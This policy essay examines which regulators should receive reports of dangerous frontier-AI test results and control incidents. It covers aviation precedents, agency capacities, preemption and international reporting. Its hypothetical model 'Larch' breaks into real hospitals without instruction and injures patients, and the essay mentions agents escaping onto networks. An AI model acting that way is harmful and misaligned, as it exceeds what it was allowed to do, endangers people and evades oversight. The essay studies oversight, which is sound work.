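Aviation offers little evidence on whether companies would test less, because close calls happen in the air whether or not anyone looks for them. Companies that report would also be harder to protect than pilots. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear by itself. An AI developer also fears lawsuits and lost customers, which no single agency can prevent. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but a regulator could not easily do the same for one of a handful of developers.

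Moran's bill protects companies that report, but the person who first notices a problem is often the one who caused it and so has a reason to hide it. An AI law could borrow the Danish protections for individual staff. An engineer who accidentally left a test machine connected to the internet would then have less reason to hide the mistake from a manager, and the company would be more likely to find out in time to report it.

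## Which regulator should receive the reports?

In 1975, the FAA tried to collect pilots' accounts of close calls itself. Pilots had reason to hold back, since the same agency could suspend their licences. A year later, NASA, which knew about aircraft and couldn't punish anyone, took over the reports. A law on AI test findings would need a recipient that companies trust in the same way, but somebody would also have to act when a company hides a result.

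### What the job requires

The regulator that receives the reports needs staff who have tested frontier models themselves, so that they know what to ask next when they read that Larch broke into a replica power grid in three of ten attempts. It needs secure systems, because it will hold many companies' worst findings, and legal power to act when a report is evasive or never arrives. It also needs someone on call at night in case an agent is loose in a hospital's network, though a biology result can usually wait until morning. Companies must trust the regulator enough to be candid, and it must be independent enough of industry and politicians that nobody can suppress a finding about a favoured company.

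The table compares nine candidates. CAISSI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the AI testing centre at NIST, formerly called CAISI.

| Candidate | Knowledge of frontier models | Staff and money | Power to demand answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Strong | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; small teams | None | Relies on companies' goodwill |
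| Commerce's export-control bureau | Limited | $191 million in fiscal 2025 | Subpoenas and compulsory surveys under existing laws | Companies know it as an enforcer |
| CISA | Strong on hacking, weak on biology | About $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but lost about a third of its staff that year | Subpoenas over cyber incidents, under CIRCIA | Already behind on its own reporting rule |
| NSA | Strong on hacking | Classified | None over private developers | Also breaks into foreign systems |
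| Super Intelligence Force | Borrowed from other agencies | Four leaders | None in statute | Political, and easy to dissolve |
| California's Cal OES | Limited, but hiring | A 24-hour warning centre | No express power to investigate | Small AI team |
| New York's new office | Untested | Fees from large developers | Can make rules | Duties start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Substantial | More than 125 staff | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines | Far from most developers |
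| Industry body | Strong | Members' fees | Whatever members or Congress grant it | Would judge its own members |

CAISSI has the most relevant experience. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial systems. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, who have had no legal duty to take part, and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities. MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST (2026), developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies join the tests.

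The centre's budget is small for the work a reporting law would add. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts its appropriation for fiscal 2026 at up to $10 million. Reading 730 reports a year would take eight officials, who at $150 an hour would cost $2.2 million of that, not including the cost of repeating any tests. IFP, a think tank, puts the budget at about $15 million, including a government loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year.

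The centre may get more money. NIST (2026) planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, and President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

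The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Fall resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. Developers may hesitate to share findings with the centre if they don't know who will run it next year.

CISA and the NSA could answer a call at any hour, and both know a lot about hacking, but neither is an obvious place to send a biology result. The two agencies also wrote the October guidance on control incidents with NIST, yet they don't describe these incidents consistently. The guidance includes events even if they affect nobody outside the company, whereas NSA (2026), which announced it, refers to actions "with real-world impacts". An engineer who read only the announcement might not report an escape that stayed on the company's own network.

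The Super Intelligence Force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, can get a company's attention faster than any of these agencies. But it has had to ask outside advisers to assess the risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the subjects they were asked about as cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". A president can easily dissolve a task force, so it is a poor place to keep records that investigators may want in five years.

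Among the regulators that already have reporting laws, the EU AI Office has the strongest powers. New York's office is part of a financial regulator that receives notices of cyber incidents from banks and insurers within 72 hours and fines firms that break its rules. Cal OES started with less relevant expertise, but it is recruiting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, now works at Cal OES.

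The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the developers are exploring an alternative, a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the body that oversees American brokers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may permit the industry to set one up.

That broker regulator, FINRA, is a private body, but federal law requires most brokerages to join it, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and it can fine or expel members. Members must report certain kinds of misconduct within 30 days. An AI version without compulsory membership would have no authority over a company that chose not to join. A board of three or four rivals would also be an odd choice to receive reports about an unreleased model, however strict its secrecy rules.

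### Candour or compulsion

The companies' cooperation with CAISSI is good evidence that a body with no power to punish can get close access, but weaker evidence that companies would tell it bad news. Handing over a model for testing helps a developer find faults before release and pleases the government, while reporting an embarrassing result mostly creates work and risk. OpenAI did not volunteer what it knew about the German wiki, and CAISSI could not have forced it to.

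A regulator with enforcement powers can demand facts missing from a report, but those powers also give companies a reason to word their reports carefully. The clearest example is the export-control bureau, which proposed the 2024 rule on reporting test results. It also decides on export licences and penalises companies that break them. A developer that needs a licence would probably have a lawyer review every sentence of a safety report, and the lawyer might remove the engineers' doubts.

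Removing enforcement altogether isn't the answer, because companies are less likely to come forward when nobody inspects them. A law could instead give the two jobs to different bodies. Suppose that CAISSI received Larch's biology result and that the Justice Department enforced the duty to report:

1. The developer sends CAISSI a short notice within the deadline.
2. CAISSI asks questions, repeats the test and warns the agencies that need to prepare. It can't pass the report to prosecutors or regulators to use against the company.
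3. If the developer ignores the questions, or if CAISSI learns of a finding the developer should have reported, it refers the matter to the Justice Department.
4. The Justice Department can then demand records, and the developer loses the protection it would have had for a prompt report.

CIRCIA, the cyber reporting law, has a similar mechanism. If a company doesn't report an incident and CISA has to subpoena the information, prosecutors and regulators may use what the company provides.

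US transport law separates the roles more fully. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine anyone, and plaintiffs can't use its accident reports as evidence when they sue for damages. The FAA makes the rules and penalises airlines. This division would suit the investigation of serious break-ins by AI agents. GovAI points out that the EU's system doesn't require an independent outsider to investigate them.

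Even when a law assigns reports and enforcement to different offices, the separation can be fairly weak. California and New York both have one office that receives reports and an attorney general who sues over violations, but in California the receiving office can share incident reports with the attorney general. The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same weakness on a larger scale. Developers would report confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, whose staff could read the reports only if they had a specific need to know. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive copies, and those who did could sue the developer for penalties. Nothing in the bill's reporting section stops them from using the developer's own report in those suits. Moran's bill would keep reports out of court in this situation.

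The Under Secretary would also work for the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Officials need a power like this, and it would make no sense to hide a dangerous result from the person who holds it.

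CAISI would probably be the best US agency to receive the reports if Congress gave it a permanent legal basis and several times its present budget. It could share a 24-hour phone line with CISA. An agency outside the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, should handle enforcement, because companies would have little faith that two offices under the same boss would stay separate.

The regulator should also accept reports from people other than developers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, although the Under Secretary would not have to review those reports. Matias and Zhang, responding to New York's new law, argue that independent incident reporting is urgent because so many agents now run on open models that no frontier developer monitors.

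### One finding, several offices

Most frontier developers operate in several jurisdictions, so even a well-chosen regulator would be one of many receiving reports. Suppose Larch's developer is based in California and also offers the model in New York and the EU. On September 13, 2027, three months after release, testers ask Larch to break into a copy of a hospital's network, and it succeeds without help. On September 27, staff find records showing that Larch has since broken into two real hospitals, in Albany and Munich, without anyone telling it to. One patient at each hospital was injured.

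| Who might have to be told | The ability found on September 13 | The break-ins found on September 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | No prompt report, because it isn't a "critical safety incident"; perhaps a mention in the next quarterly summary | October 12, as a loss of control that caused injury |
| New York's office | The same | September 30, under the same definition |
| Police or another suitable authority | No | September 28, if anyone is still in imminent danger |
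| EU AI Office | A revised model report, due five business days after the developer completes it, if the result undermines the case for the model's safety | October 2 as a serious cybersecurity breach, or October 12 as serious harm to health |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | No "control incident", because testers asked for the attack | Voluntary; a "control incident" with no fixed deadline |
| Super Intelligence Force | Probably not "rogue behavior" | "Immediately", though the October statement names no penalty |

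The table shows two faults. The developer does not have to report the test result promptly to any American office, even though that result could have prevented the injuries. After the break-ins, the developer may have to report to six recipients under several definitions, with legal deadlines of one to 15 days, but none of those deadlines applies to telling the hospitals.

If California, New York and the EU each adopted their own rule for test findings, the September 13 column would also fill up. A single entry point could prevent this. The developer would submit one form by the earliest deadline, and the office that received it would forward it to every authority legally entitled to it. Each authority could still ask its own questions.

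The United States already has something like a single entry point for reports of oil and chemical spills. A company calls the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs around the clock, and the centre alerts the federal and state officials responsible for the area. But for many chemical releases, the company must also notify state and local emergency officials itself. A single entry point saves little work unless the forwarded report satisfies each law's reporting requirement.

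California's SB 53 partly solves this problem by letting Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, even if the state never gets a report. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA seems too loose to qualify because it sets no deadline. A federal law with a 72-hour deadline could easily qualify if it covered the same events.

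A single entry point would also create a single point of failure, since a clerk who misread a form could leave regulators in New York or Brussels uninformed. Automatic forwarding would reduce that risk but send every report to every office, including those with the weakest security. For findings about weapons, it would be safer to forward only a notice that a report exists and let officials read the details at the office that received the report.

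### State or federal control?

The dispute over preemption could decide whether the states receive reports at all. Preemption normally requires a federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises, but the Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts:

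- An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- A White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where the two conflict.

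EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. Its argument about the executive order looks strong, since the order directs lawsuits and withholds money but does not itself cancel any state law. By late November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling on the question.

Congress has the authority but has not used it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have restricted state laws for three years. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft.

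The word "new" is open to dispute. SB 53 was already in force when Obernolte introduced the bill, so one could argue that its reporting duty would survive. But according to Trahan's July summary, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Even if the duty survived, California might lose the power to improve its law, because the amendments Governor Newsom has requested to cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach would be new obligations.

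The timing could also leave a gap in reporting. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and state duties lapsed that day, developers might not have to report to any office until August 28. Congress could easily fix this by keeping the state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready, as a supporter of the bill quoted by Capitol Releases wants.

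Trahan has since shifted further in favor of state authority. Broadband Breakfast reports that her November 19 summary calls for "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force if they protected people more than the federal law. Democrats take control of the House in January, when the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, so this version may well be the starting point for the next Congress.

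The case for federal control is strongest on security and expertise. Cal OES can't easily check whether Larch's biology result is real, while a federal centre can call on weapons experts and classified laboratories. A finding about a model sold nationwide concerns all 50 states equally, and 50 separate definitions would waste the time of the few engineers who can explain the finding. Obernolte's office argues for a single "national, risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

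States can reply that their laws exist, while the federal duty to report test results ended when the president changed. A second recipient also provides some protection if the federal office is short of money or reluctant to embarrass a company close to the White House.

A federal floor suits reporting better than a ban on state rules, because a company can comply with both a broad state trigger and a federal one. The hard part is deciding which law is more protective. Suppose California required reports of dangerous test results within 15 days, while federal law required reports of incidents within 72 hours and ignored test results. California's law would cover more but set a later deadline. Comparing the two laws duty by duty would resolve most such cases. In this example, the federal deadline would apply to incidents, and California's rule would still apply to test results.

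### Beyond the United States

British ministers don't want to require testing without other countries. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would put international principles ahead of a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. It is reasonable to worry about driving companies away, since they sometimes keep products out of markets whose rules they dislike, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU. But reporting costs companies far less than testing, and few would leave Britain to avoid sending a short notice. Britain's AI Security Institute is also capable of handling the reports. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year, several times CAISSI's budget.

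Burnham's alternative is the Manchester Compact, which Britain would pursue while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set it out on November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Including risks matters because a promise to disclose only incidents would leave out Larch's biology result. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there could cover nearly every frontier developer. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so a strict reporting deadline is unlikely.

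Governments don't always report promptly, even when a treaty requires it. The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. In December 2019, the organization's office in China learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. A country that believed it was in a race to build powerful AI would have even more reason to keep quiet about a new AI capability.

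Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report sufficiently serious network incidents within one hour, and most other operators to do so within four. These deadlines are much shorter than any in American or European AI law. But the rules cover damage to networks, systems and data, so they would not require a Chinese developer that made Larch's biology finding to report it. Providers of public generative AI services must also tell the authorities about illegal content they discover, but a dangerous ability is not illegal content. The reports go to Chinese officials, who have no duty to share them abroad.

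An American or European law can reach a foreign developer that sells in its market. It is much harder to enforce against a company that puts a model online for anyone to download and has no office or assets in that market. Chinese companies release many of the most capable models of this kind. Governments can at least test these models themselves. In September 2025, CAISSI's predecessor published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on the most secure of them were about 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. But governments can begin such tests only after release, and the tests don't cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

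Warnings about faulty test environments would be the easiest reports to exchange with a rival government, because every country has an interest in keeping foreign agents out of its hospitals. Daws notes that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the Super Intelligence Force to make dialogue with China one of its priorities. That dialogue could begin with these warnings, long before either side was willing to describe what its newest model could do.
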